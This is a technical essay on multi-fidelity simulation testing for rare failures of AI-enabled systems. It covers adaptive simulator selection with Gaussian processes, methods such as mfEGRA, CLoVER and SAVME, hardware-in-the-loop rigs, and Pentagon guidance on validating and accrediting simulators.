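An adaptive multi-fidelity search decides before every run which scenario to test and which simulator to use. Screening, importance sampling and control variates instead give each simulator a fixed job before testing starts. The argument for deciding run by run is that no fixed order of simulators suits every scenario. For the uncrewed aircraft, a point-mass model might predict the miss distance in clear air so well that a slow run would add almost no information. In haze, where the outcome depends on the camera software, a hundred fast runs might add less information than one slow run.

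Chaudhuri and Willcox describe the ideal choice as the scenario $x$ and simulator $\ell$ that maximize

$$\frac{\text{expected reduction in uncertainty from running } x \text{ in } \ell}{c_\ell}$$

where $c_\ell$ is the cost of one run in simulator $\ell$. The uncertainty may concern the failure probability, the worst scenario or anything else the tester wants to know. To apply the rule, the tester needs a statistical model that predicts the slow simulator's results in untested scenarios and shows how much each possible run would narrow those predictions.

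### A Gaussian process that links the simulators

Most methods of this kind use a Gaussian process, the type of surrogate model Renganathan and Booth used. It works best with graded results, so the tester replaces the pass-or-fail result with a safety margin. For the aircraft, the margin could be the miss distance minus the smallest distance allowed, so a negative margin is a failure.

The model starts from a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that sets how closely the margins of two scenarios should be related. It is large for similar scenarios and close to zero for very different ones. Suppose the tester has run several scenarios and obtained the margins $\mathbf{y}$. In the simplest version, without noise, the prediction for a new scenario $x$ has mean and variance

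$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}_x K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_x K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{k}_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each tested scenario, and $K$ holds the kernel values among the tested scenarios themselves. The mean is a weighted sum of earlier results. The variance is small near tested scenarios and grows with distance from them. It does not depend on the results $\mathbf{y}$, so for a given kernel the tester can calculate how much a run would reduce the uncertainty before making it.

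*On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual way to link two simulators, which is to scale the fast one's result and add a correction:

$$H(x)=\eta\,L(x)+\delta(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant, and $L$ and $\delta$ each have their own Gaussian process. Many fast runs establish the shape of $L$, and a few scenarios run in both simulators establish $\delta$. A fast run narrows the prediction of the slow result in that scenario and in similar ones, but only slow runs can reduce the uncertainty in $\delta$.

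Marques, Lam and Willcox (2018), in *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources*, instead model each fast simulator as the slow one plus its own error. This does not require ranking the fast simulators, which helps if one simplifies the aircraft's aerodynamics and another simplifies its sensors.

### One choice in numbers

In *mfEGRA*, Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox (2019) choose the scenario first and then the simulator. The example below applies a simplified version of their rule to invented predictions from the linked model for three encounters between the uncrewed aircraft and crossing traffic.

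| Encounter | Predicted margin in the slow simulator | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 m | 50 m | almost 0% |
| B | 20 m | 25 m | 21% |
| C | −200 m | 40 m | almost 100% |

For the first step, Chaudhuri and colleagues use a score called expected feasibility, which is high when a margin is both uncertain and close to zero:

$$\mathrm{EF}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{2\sigma(x)-|y|,\,0\}\right]$$

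where $y$ is a margin drawn from the model's prediction for $x$. The score is about 25 meters for B, 0.02 meters for C and less than 0.001 meters for A. The tester therefore chooses B, the only encounter whose verdict is in real doubt.

The second step compares the simulators at B. The variance there is 625 (25 squared). With $\eta$ taken as 1, 400 of this comes from uncertainty about the fast simulator's result and 225 from uncertainty about the correction. A fast run would remove 400 in 0.3 seconds, or about 1,300 per second. A slow run would remove all 625 but take 300 seconds, or about 2 per second, so the tester makes the fast run.

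Suppose the fast run gives a margin of 5 meters instead of the expected 20. The predicted slow margin is now 5 meters, with a standard deviation of 15 meters, and the chance of failure has risen to 37%. Repeating the fast run would add nothing, so if the tester stays with B, the next run goes to the slow simulator. If that run gives −10 meters, the aircraft has failed. A simple screen would have discarded this encounter because the aircraft passed in the fast simulator. The correction is −15 meters, which also lowers the predictions for similar encounters. For example, a nearby encounter with a fast margin of 12 meters becomes a suspected failure.

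The full rule in mfEGRA adds up the expected information gain over many scenarios, with more weight on those near the boundary between pass and fail, and divides the total by the run's computing time. When the rule selects the slow model, Chaudhuri and colleagues also run all the fast models on the same scenario, so the linked model continues to be updated with direct comparisons between fast and slow results.

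### Looking for the worst scenario or for the boundary

Much of the work on choosing simulators comes from Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to look for the highest or lowest value of a function that is slow to evaluate. In testing, it looks for the scenario with the smallest margin. Once such a search has found a failure with a margin of −150 meters, it may use several runs to check whether a nearby scenario reaches −160, which adds little information about how often the aircraft fails.

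Estimating the failure probability requires finding the boundary of the failure region. Margins of −150 and −160 are both failures, so a boundary search would ignore the difference between them and use its runs on scenarios with margins close to zero. It must also find the edges of every separate piece of the failure region, while a search for the worst scenario can stop at one piece.

The algorithm by Marques and colleagues, called CLoVER, measures uncertainty about the boundary directly. For each scenario, it calculates the probability that the margin is clearly negative, close to zero or clearly positive, and then the entropy of those three probabilities:

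$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3}P_i\ln P_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all three are equally likely. CLoVER averages entropy across all scenarios, then chooses the scenario and simulator together to get the largest expected reduction in this average per unit of computation. On a mathematical function with two inputs and two fast approximations, it used a median total computation equivalent to 18.1 slow runs, compared with 38.0 using the slow function alone. In a model of a chemical reactor with one varying input, it used four slow runs to find the point where the reactor becomes unstable.

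The tests of mfEGRA used the same function and a simulated acoustic horn, which fails if it reflects too much sound. The numbers below are the equivalent slow runs needed to bring the median error in the failure probability below 0.1%.

| Problem | Failure probability | Slow model alone | mfEGRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with two inputs | 0.30 | 48 | 26 | 46% |
| Horn with three inputs | 0.38 | 25 | 19 | 24% |
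| Same horn, choosing only among 100,000 random scenarios | 0.38 | 22 | 12 | 45% |
| Horn with four inputs, choosing in the same way | 0.0072 | 48 | 25 | 48% |

The comparison method also used a Gaussian process to place its runs, so the savings are on top of an already efficient search. But even the rarest failure in the table is 72 times as common as the aircraft's. About ten of 100,000 random aircraft scenarios would be failures, and the 10 or 15 starting runs used in these tests would almost certainly contain none. The model would then have to predict that a failure region exists using only the margins by which those runs passed.

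The 0.1% error is mfEGRA's difference from a reference estimate based on 100,000 slow runs of the four-input horn. That reference has a random error of about 3.7%, so mfEGRA's error relative to the true value could be larger than 0.1%.

CLoVER and mfEGRA estimate the failure probability by using the fitted model to classify many random scenarios without running them. An error in the model therefore directly changes the estimate, unlike in importance sampling. Chaudhuri and Willcox point to CAMERA, a later method that combines this kind of adaptive choice with importance sampling.

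### Falsification with two or three simulators

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, searched for the worst scenario for controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning. The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a lunar lander, and driving a car on a highway, past a merge and through a roundabout. They linked the simulators with the scaled model above and chose each run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the worst scenario per unit of computation.

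The less faithful simulators were made by changing settings. On the highway, the fastest simulator used 23 cars instead of 25, fewer time steps, and noisier measurements of position and speed. In the roundabout, it made the other drivers more polite. Some of these changes alter the simulated world more than they simplify it, so the results may not carry over to a point-mass model of an aircraft.

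The table compares the simulation effort per confirmed failure with that of Bayesian optimization in the slow simulator alone. The ranges cover the versions with two and three simulators.

| System | Cost ratio of the fastest simulator | Share of slow runs, two simulators | Share of slow runs, three simulators | Reduction in cost per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1/20.8 | 23% | 23% | 32–50% |
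| Lunar lander | 1/4.5 | 27% | 29% | 65–69% |
| Highway | 1/14.5 | 11% | 9% | 18–26% |
| Merge | 1/2.6 | 8% | 50% | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | 1/27.2 | 13% | 14% | 61–70% |

A faster simulator did not reliably produce a larger saving. The lunar lander's fast simulator was only slightly faster than the high-fidelity one, but the failures it found were usually real. The highway's fast simulator had a much larger speed advantage but saved far less. Shahrooei and colleagues suggest that the linked model becomes less accurate as the number of uncertain inputs grows, and the highway had nine.

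Adding a third simulator can remove most of the benefit, as in the merge. The search with three simulators made half its runs in the slow one and another 31% in a middle one that was only 1.2 times faster. By the measured run times, its average run took 83% as long as a slow run, compared with 44% for the search with two simulators. The saving of about 3% that the paper's text attributes to the two-simulator search therefore seems to belong to the three-simulator search.

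Shahrooei and colleagues multiplied the speed advantage of each fast simulator by a measure of how closely its trajectories matched the slow ones, so the search penalized an inaccurate simulator more than its running time alone would imply.

In four of the five systems, 200 runs of the slow simulator alone produced more real failures than 200 runs spread across the simulators, which is unsurprising because the slow runs took more computing time in total. TuRBO, which uses only the slow simulator and concentrates its search around the best result so far, is a more serious challenge to using several simulators. It found the most real failures in three systems, and on the highway it took less computing time per failure than the search with three simulators. A better search algorithm can therefore sometimes save as much computing time as a second simulator. These experiments don't test the search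 on very rare failures, because 200 runs were enough to find several.

### Learning which simulator settings to use

A modern simulator may have dozens of settings that affect its speed and realism. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) made choosing which settings to simplify part of the search. They tested a car equipped with a camera and a laser scanner in a commercial 3D driving simulator with 16 adjustable settings, such as shadows, viewing distance and the number of time steps per second.

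During training, the algorithm ran every scenario twice, once with the recommended settings and once with a trial combination. A trial succeeded if both runs produced the same verdict and the trial run stayed within a time limit, such as 30% of the time taken with the recommended settings. The algorithm counted successful and unsuccessful trials for each value of each setting. It used these counts to randomly draw a plausible success rate for each value, then tried the value with the highest rate. This method, Thompson sampling, favors values that have worked well but still tries those with little evidence. A second set of counts recorded which scenario conditions led to failures with the recommended settings.

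After 500 pairs of runs with the 30% limit, the learned settings used 2 time steps per second instead of 10, turned off shadows and reduced the viewing distance from 5,000 meters to 286. Runs took a quarter of the time they took with the full settings. The car failed under both the learned and the full settings in 74% of the evaluation scenarios, compared with 17% of random scenarios under the full settings. The search found 18 times as many failures per hour, and the faster runs and better choice of scenarios contributed about equally to this increase. The time saved made up for the training time within 50 to 80 minutes. On two new types of scenario, starting from the learned settings led to 50–100% more failures being found than starting from scratch.

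The time limit had to be realistic. When Schlichting and colleagues lowered it to 20%, the share of scenarios with a failure in both runs fell to 29%. They also note that the method treats the settings as independent, although two simplifications that are harmless separately might cause harm when combined.

Rare failures would cause another problem, because the success rule counts agreement on passes as much as agreement on failures. In random aircraft scenarios, a simulator that never reported a failure would agree with the slow one 9,999 times out of 10,000. SAVME reduces this problem by shifting toward scenarios that fail, but only after it has found some, which was easy with a baseline failure rate of 17%.

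### Selection rules in 2025 and 2026

More recent work keeps the linked model and the rule based on cost, but tries to make them work with more inputs and less data. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reviews the main rules. Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient select the run with the greatest expected gain per unit of cost, while max-value entropy search selects the run that most reduces uncertainty about the optimum. Max-value entropy search requires a quantity that is too hard to compute exactly. Alternatives that use deep neural networks need more data than a tester with an expensive rig has.

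The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of simulators. In tests reported in *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026), expected improvement did far better on one standard function than two other multi-fidelity rules, which typically converged about as fast as a search using the slow model alone. When the problem had more inputs, the starting runs were too sparse to show reliably how the simulators were related.

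*MF-SCBO* (2026) extends the approach to constrained problems and tests it on functions with up to 100 inputs. Using several levels of fidelity usually worked better than using one. The exceptions occurred when low-fidelity runs needed only slightly less computation than high-fidelity ones, because the many low-fidelity runs then used more computation than they saved. The driving tests in *SimFusion* could have the same problem, since the fast simulator there was only slightly faster.

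These results come from mathematical functions and engineering designs, which are probably smoother than the behavior of software that switches between modes. Chaudhuri and Willcox think probabilistic neural networks could be one way to handle larger problems, but say that versions combining several fidelities still need much work. Gaussian processes also limit how many fast runs a tester can use, because the computing time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. An ordinary Gaussian process could not use all the million results that the aircraft's fast simulator can produce in a few days.

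### A test planner for the Pentagon

Defense testers often have to show that a system meets a list of requirements, which is a different task from finding its worst scenario. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) proposed an early version of adaptive test planning for cars. It ranks four sources of evidence by fidelity (past data, computer simulation, augmented-reality tests with a real car, and road tests) and chooses the next test by its information gain and cost.

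Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, present a planner for defense testing, developed at Purdue University with funding from the Pentagon's operational test office. It assigns each requirement a probability $P$ that the system satisfies it. The uncertainty is the entropy

$$-P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 when $P$ is 50% and falls to 0 as the tester becomes certain either way. The planner selects a test by weighing the expected reduction in entropy against the cost, updates $P$ by Bayes' rule after the result, and stops when the entropy is below 0.01. That corresponds to a probability above about 99.9% that the system meets the requirement, or below about 0.1%.

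Suppose a system that meets a requirement would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 20% of the time. Starting from 50%, one pass raises the probability to

$$P=\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.20}\approx 83\%$$

and lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.67. Five independent passes in a row bring it below 0.01. A more realistic test would separate the two cases more sharply, for example by reducing the 20%, but it would also cost more.

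The demonstration used YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in images, on video from a simulated car driving through a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain and direct overhead sunlight, with 25% of the view blocked at random, and at 30 frames per second. YOLOv8 also had to identify vehicles with an average confidence above 80%. Seif and colleagues report that the planner cut the cost of testing by 41% and explored a wider range of test settings.

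The example shows how a program could choose between test settings when it has explicit requirements and a limited budget. It cannot show whether the planner would find a rare failure, because a detector can average above 80% confidence and still miss one truck in an unusual combination of rain and glare. The test also covers only detection, so it does not show whether a missed vehicle would lead to a collision.

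Checking a requirement about a rare event can take thousands of runs. Suppose the tester must distinguish an aircraft that fails in 1 of 10,000 scenarios from one that fails in 1 of 1,000. The first would pass a random scenario 99.99% of the time and the second 99.9%, so each pass provides little evidence. If the tester initially considers the two equally likely, it would take about 7,800 passes in a row to bring the entropy below 0.01. The planner could reduce that number only by choosing scenarios in which the two aircraft would behave more differently, which would require some idea of where failures occur.

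### When a fast simulator misleads the search

A linked model uses the fast simulator's results to help predict the slow simulator's, so errors in the fast simulator can distort the choice of every later run. *BISTRO* (2025), a paper on optimization under uncertainty, notes that misleading low-fidelity models have made some multi-fidelity methods slower than using the high-fidelity model alone.

Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, searched for the maximum of a function with six inputs, with the help of a second source that used one-fifth as much of the budget per run. When the second source was a biased version of the same function, the multi-fidelity search was faster than a search with the main function alone. When it was an unrelated function, the multi-fidelity search never reached the accuracy of the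 simpler search, on average over 100 repetitions, probably because it used too many runs to establish that the two sources were unrelated. In a variant where a run of the unrelated source used 80% as much of the budget as a run of the main function, one common rule for choosing between them still put 82% of its budget into the unrelated source.

Starting with too much confidence in the fast source made this worse. Some linked models include a number for how faithful each source is, and raising it for the unrelated function made the ordinary methods fail. A tester who sets this number too high for a simulator could cause the same failure.

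Mikkola and colleagues propose a safeguard that runs a cautious search alongside the multi-fidelity one. The cautious search proposes only slow runs. The tester accepts the multi-fidelity proposal instead if it passes two checks:

- The linked model must already predict the result of the cautious proposal with little uncertainty, so that skipping that run loses little.
- The multi-fidelity proposal must promise enough information per unit of cost.

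If either check fails, the tester makes the cautious slow run. When the linked model's prediction replaces a skipped run, the cautious search treats the prediction as a real result.

With one unreliable source, this kept the search performing close to how it would with the high-fidelity function alone. It also kept much of the benefit of good sources, though not always. In a test that tuned a machine learning model using a very accurate source that needed a tenth of the computation, one protected version eventually fell behind its unprotected counterpart.

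Mikkola and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the protected search can do than an ordinary search that uses only the high-fidelity source. The limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so it is useful only early in a search. The proof assumes that the tester knows the correct kernel. If the linked model's predictions are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low, they will still pass the first check.

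A tester can also check the fast simulator before relying on it. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) tests whether the design that looks best in a fast simulator is also good according to the reference. For the aircraft, the tester could take the encounters with the smallest margins in the fast simulator, run them in the slow one, and compare their margins there with those from slow runs chosen without the fast simulator. If the margins were no smaller, that would be a reason to search with the slow simulator alone.

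Such a check can still miss a fast simulator that is accurate in most conditions and wrong in one. Chaudhuri and Willcox list this kind of uneven fidelity as a challenge for optimization under uncertainty. Suppose the tester has compared the aircraft's two simulators only in clear air, where the corrections are small. If the kernel treats haze as a minor change, the linked model will predict small corrections in haze too, with little uncertainty, and the selection rule will give haze low priority for slow runs. The tester can guard against this by reserving some slow runs for conditions the rule would not choose, and by checking how often the results fall outside the predicted range.

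## Relying on the real software and hardware

Reserving some slow runs for unusual conditions such as haze helps only if the slow simulator can reproduce the failure. Some engineers doubt that most simulators can. Failures of learned software may depend on exact timing, fine sensor detail or the behavior of a particular processor, and simplified simulators leave these out. These engineers would therefore spend most of the test budget running the actual software on the computer that will fly the aircraft. The Pentagon accepts much of this argument, but its guidance still gives simpler simulators a role because realistic tests are too slow to find a rare failure by chance.

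### What simplification can remove

Suppose the uncrewed aircraft's tracking software checks for new detections every 50 milliseconds (the numbers are invented). In clear air, the detection software needs 40 milliseconds per image, so every check finds a fresh position for the other aircraft. In haze, it must sort through more doubtful objects and needs 90 milliseconds, so a fresh position arrives only at every second check. The uncrewed aircraft reacts slightly later but still breaks off in time. In haze over cluttered terrain, the detection software needs 140 milliseconds, so a position arrives only every 150 milliseconds. If the tracker discards any target after 120 milliseconds without a detection, it drops the other aircraft before each new position arrives, so it never builds a track and the uncrewed aircraft never breaks off.

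A point-mass simulator that detects traffic instantly shows a pass in all three cases. So does a simulator that uses a realistic average delay, because the failure occurs only when the delay is unusually long. The miss distance hardly changes until the delay crosses the limit, so it gives little warning of the failure.

Learned software also makes it harder to decide which sensor details a simulator can omit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that machine learning models can be sensitive to features of the data that seem irrelevant to people and to conventional algorithms. For example, a radar engineer might leave out a faint pattern that the receiver's electronics add to every return, because a conventional tracker ignores it. But a learned classifier may depend on that pattern without anyone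 knowing.

The same software can produce different results on different processors. Many learned models calculate with low-precision numbers, and two processors may round those numbers differently or add them in a different order. The difference is usually harmless. But if the software reports an aircraft only when its confidence is at least 0.5, and the score is 0.501 on a workstation and 0.499 on the flight computer, only the workstation will report the aircraft.

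Experience with weapons in general partly supports the skeptics. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that operational test conditions routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes. Programs can afford few such tests, so most of the failures these tests reveal are probably fairly common under realistic conditions, yet earlier testing missed them. That is a good reason to distrust the earlier tests, but not evidence that realistic tests find rare failures.

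### A hardware-in-the-loop run, step by step

A hardware-in-the-loop rig tests the real flight computer without flying the aircraft. In the crossing-traffic encounter, one cycle of a run might go as follows:

1. A simulation computer moves the simulated world forward by one millisecond. It calculates the new positions of both aircraft and the effects of wind and haze.
2. It works out what each sensor would measure and turns the result into the signals that the flight computer normally receives, such as video frames or radar messages.
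3. The flight computer processes those signals with its normal software and sends commands to the control surfaces and the engine.
4. The rig reads the commands. It passes them either to real actuators, whose movement it measures, or to a model of the actuators.
5. The simulation computer calculates how the aircraft responds, waits until the millisecond is over and starts the next cycle.

Some steps overlap in practice because the flight computer may spend many cycles processing one image while the simulated world keeps moving. A five-minute encounter takes 300,000 cycles and five minutes of real time.

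The fixed clock makes the timing realistic, but it also limits how detailed the simulated world can be. If the simulation computer needs 1.2 milliseconds for a one-millisecond cycle, the flight computer receives its data late for a reason that would not occur in flight, and the testers may have to discard the run. An ordinary simulation can take ten seconds to draw one detailed camera image, but a rig has to finish each image on time. A rig may therefore have less realistic scenery than a software simulation, even though its computing is more realistic.

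Such a run can reveal the dropped track if the simulated clutter loads the detection software as heavily as real clutter would. It can also reveal messages that arrive in the wrong order, memory that fills up during a long mission, or a computer that restarts too slowly after a power interruption.

The the point where the rig feeds in its signals determines which parts of the system stay simulated. If the rig sends video directly to the flight computer, the test omits the camera, including its lens flare and focusing errors. If a real camera films a screen, the test includes the lens, but an ordinary screen can't match the brightness of the sun. In both cases, the air, the weather and the other aircraft are still simulated. The real computer may also behave differently in a cool laboratory than in a hot equipment bay, where it might slow down to avoid overheating.

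### The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook

In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes the most faithful simulation of an AI-enabled system as one that runs the actual software in real time, with realistic sensor inputs. It warns that a simulation that doesn't run the actual software on its intended operating system and processors may miss important failure modes. Many of the driving and drone studies used a full software simulation on a workstation as their high-fidelity reference, which does not meet this standard, however good its physics.

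The guidebook also lists reasons why even a simulation that meets the standard is hard to validate. Timing errors in the simulated sensor signals can cause false behavior. Randomness in the algorithms, actuators and computing times is hard to reproduce. Live tests cover only a small part of the conditions of interest and may leave out large numbers of complex threats.

According to a footnote, existing validation methods cannot cover regions where testers have no live data and the system's behavior may be highly nonlinear. In the tracking example, the aircraft stops reacting when detection takes 140 milliseconds. If testers had flight data only for 40 and 90 milliseconds, with the aircraft reacting a little later at 90, a straight-line prediction for 140 would be another small delay. Rare failures are especially likely to lie in such regions, since testers seldom have live data for unusual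 combinations of conditions. The limit also applies to a hardware rig wherever its result depends on a simulated sensor or opponent.

The guidebook nevertheless suggests that one option may be to combine live testing with a series of simulations of increasing fidelity. Following Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, who study the safety of self-driving cars, it says that higher-fidelity simulations should validate lower-fidelity ones and deliberately check their known simplifications. If the point-mass model assumes instant detection, for example, the next simulator should vary the clutter to find when that assumption fails. Replaying only the scenarios that the point-mass model flags might never test the assumption. The guidebook reports no experiment showing how well such a series works.

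The system's design can also affect how much realism testers need. The guidebook suggests that if a simple monitor can override the learned software, testers may be able to simulate the monitor in detail and the learned part more simply. This could help with the uncrewed aircraft, but only if the monitor has its own way of locating traffic. A monitor that relies on the same tracker would lose the other aircraft at the same moment.

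### Later guidance on combining the levels

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes a repeated cycle of tests at several levels of fidelity. Testers first run a large batch of low-fidelity tests, then check the results with a few high-fidelity ones. If the results disagree, the low-fidelity model or one of its assumptions is usually wrong. The testers fix it, test again, and gradually add AI components and more demanding conditions. In each cycle, they use earlier results to choose the conditions that should provide the most information.

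The same guidebook recommends automated boundary search, which looks for conditions where a model's output changes rapidly and selects them for real-world tests. It names three tools, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for uncrewed vehicles, but gives no results for any of them. It also says the method requires sufficiently representative models, and the skeptics dispute whether models meet that requirement.

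The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (May 2025) recommends another way to choose live tests. Testers fit a fast statistical model, similar to the surrogates used in importance sampling, to the simulator's results. They should then collect more live data on inputs that strongly affect those results, and can collect less on inputs that have little effect. This is sensible for inputs that the simulator represents well, but an input that it omits cannot affect its results. A point-mass model omits processor load, for example, so load would appear unimportant, and testers could run fewer live tests for the failures that worry the skeptics most.

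### Approving a simulator for a stated use

The Pentagon approves simulators through verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines the three steps. Verification checks that the simulation matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for that use. The effort should be proportionate to the importance and risk of the decision. A test team cannot give final approval to its own model of an enemy pilot, because the Defense Intelligence Agency is the final authority on whether models of foreign forces are valid.

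Stricter rules apply when simulation results replace required live data in operational or live-fire tests. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out these rules and explicitly includes hardware-in-the-loop simulations, so a rig with a real flight computer also needs accreditation.

Testers are not allowed to validate a simulation with the data they used to build, fit or train it. That would rule out checking a surrogate against its own training runs, which is what Renganathan and Booth's correction does. Where testers have no live data, they can compare the simulation with a more detailed one, study how sensitive it is to its inputs, or ask experts to review it. They can also separately validate the simulation's parts and the connections between them. In some cases, the lack of live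 data may still prevent accreditation for the conditions it affects.

These rules seem to allow multi-fidelity testing, although neither document discusses it. A program could seek approval to use a fast simulator only for choosing which scenarios to run on the rig, and would still have to confirm every failure there. Using the fast simulator as a control variate should require stronger evidence, because its results would enter the final estimate directly.

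Even a careful comparison with live data may reveal little about rare failures. Suppose tests on the rig give the aircraft a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true value is 1 in 100. Thirty live flights would still produce no failures 74% of the time, which would seem consistent with the rig's estimate. Testers can compare miss distances instead, since every flight provides one, but good agreement in ordinary encounters would not rule out the dropped track.

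The rules are also still developing. The February 2025 guidebook noted that the armed services had not published procedures for applying VV and A to machine learning models. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon testing and systems engineering policies by the end of the year, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

### Fast models for building autonomy

Defense programs often use fast models to develop autonomy rather than to search for its failures. *AIR* (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements), a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is developing AI agents for air combat beyond visual range. It is also creating fast, accurate models that represent uncertainty and improve automatically with more data. The agents are meant to work with fully integrated sensors and cope with deception and incomplete knowledge of the enemy. DefenseScoop's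 *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* describes the original 2022 plan for a four-year program with $70 million in awards. Under that plan, the agents would also have to work with weapons and electronic warfare, and would fly on F-16s before moving to drones.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that the program had reached flight testing, with an AI agent controlling a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays on board to monitor the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The modification automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. DARPA plans to test several agents in flight and then run exercises with more than one aircraft.

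A fast model that leaves out some rare failures can still be useful for training if the agent learns good tactics for most situations. But a fast model used to search for the agent's failures has to produce ones that also occur on the rig or in flight.

A model that was good for training may be a poor choice for the search. The agent has had many chances to learn from its mistakes in that model, so its remaining failures are more likely to involve something the model gets wrong. Testers could reduce this problem by searching in a separately built simulator, though both simulators may still leave out the same effects.

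DARPA's public accounts of AIR describe using the models in developing the agents. They do not report using the fast models to search for rare failures and then checking those failures on a rig or in flight, or any resulting reduction in test runs.

A project on autonomous ground vehicles for infantry squads also used fast simulation for development. The vehicles were meant to do some of the work of junior squad members. Engineers developed perception, basic movement and local path planning in a detailed simulator. They used SimJr, a lightweight simulator written in Java, for tactical behavior such as keeping formation or carrying out a reconnaissance task alone.

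This division saves time because software that chooses a formation doesn't need a detailed image of every bush. But the two simulators tested different parts of the software, so the scheme could not show whether a failure in one would also occur in the other. A vehicle might keep formation in SimJr and avoid obstacles in the detailed simulator, yet fail when the formation sends it behind a wall where its sensors lose track of the squad.

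The engineers also recorded the inputs to each software module so they could replay them to test the module separately. Replay works well for finding out why a module failed. It is less useful for testing a repair, because the recorded inputs stay the same even if the repaired module makes the vehicle turn left instead of right. The project's hardware-in-the-loop test connected a real tablet to simulated vehicles and people. It tested the user interface on the actual device without deploying a vehicle, but it did not test a vehicle's onboard computer.

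Researchers have also worked on multi-fidelity testing itself for the Pentagon's operational test office. In *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) included it in a larger research program and planned case studies on defense programs for the following year. Seif and colleagues published demonstrations in 2024 using drone video and a simulated car, but neither measured how well a low-fidelity simulator finds rare failures in a complete military system.

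The lack of public results is only weak evidence that nobody has done this. DARPA wanted AIR teams with clearance for highly classified work, and the Pentagon requires programs to protect simulation reports that reveal a weakness an enemy could exploit. Outsiders may soon learn less about how weapons perform in tests, because the Pentagon has ended its public weapons testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

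### Telling the rig where to look

Supporters of the other approaches can accept nearly everything the skeptics say about simplified simulators and still reply that a realistic rig is of little use for finding rare failures unless testers have a way to choose which scenarios to run. With random scenarios, a single rig would need about five weeks on average to produce one failure of the uncrewed aircraft. Live trials are scarcer than rig runs, and DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics among the limits on live testing.

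The February guidebook also supports this reply. It quotes a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then check the unusual ones in real-world tests. It notes that others have concluded that live testing alone will not be enough for AI-enabled systems.

Testers can use the hardware to improve the fast simulator before they search with it. For the uncrewed aircraft, they could feed the flight computer a few hundred images with different amounts of clutter and record how long each one takes to process. The fast simulator could then apply a realistic delay in every scenario. It would also need the real tracking software, since a simple rule such as "detects anything within five kilometers" doesn't model tracks and so can't reproduce a dropped one. With both changes, testers could find the dropped-track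 failure in the example using the fast simulator, then check it on the rig.

This works only for effects that someone has thought to measure. A fast simulator with realistic delays would still miss a failure caused by rounding on the flight processor or by an unknown pattern in the radar signal. Finding such failures would again require rig runs chosen independently of the fast simulator's results. The number of runs needed depends largely on how often the system fails in the same scenarios in both simulators.

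## Whether the two simulators fail in the same places

Two simulators can give the same result in most scenarios even if most failures occur in only one of them. Supporters of screening assume that most high-fidelity failures also occur in the fast simulator, while skeptics expect the most important ones to be missing there. In the published comparisons, which involve cars and small drones, the overlap in failures depends on the system under test and how the testers chose the scenarios, as well as on the simulators.

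### Agreement on passes and agreement on failures

In the invented aircraft example, the two simulators give the same result in 999,860 of a million scenarios, or 99.986%. All but 80 of those matches are passes, and a simulator that never reported a failure would match slightly more often.

A more useful measure counts only the scenarios that fail in at least one simulator. In the example, 80 of these 220 scenarios (36%) fail in both. Adding more safe scenarios raises the overall agreement but leaves this figure unchanged.

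The two simulators' failure regions may overlap poorly because their edges are in slightly different places. If the fast simulator lets the aircraft turn a little too tightly, some encounters that end in failure in the slow simulator will end in a near miss in the fast one. Testers can catch many of these by replaying near misses as well as failures in the slow simulator. The problem is more serious when a whole part of the failure region is missing from the fast simulator. For example, a fast simulator without a camera model may show the aircraft passing well clear of traffic in haze, so replaying near misses would not help.

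### SimFusion's paired tests

Sorokin and colleagues measured agreement between simulators for two automated driving systems. Autoware Mini ran in CARLA, which simulates laser scans and vehicle physics, and in a simpler simulator that gives the software the exact positions of obstacles. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional one. The three kinds of test were a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, a slower car cutting in, and a lane change on a highway with other traffic.

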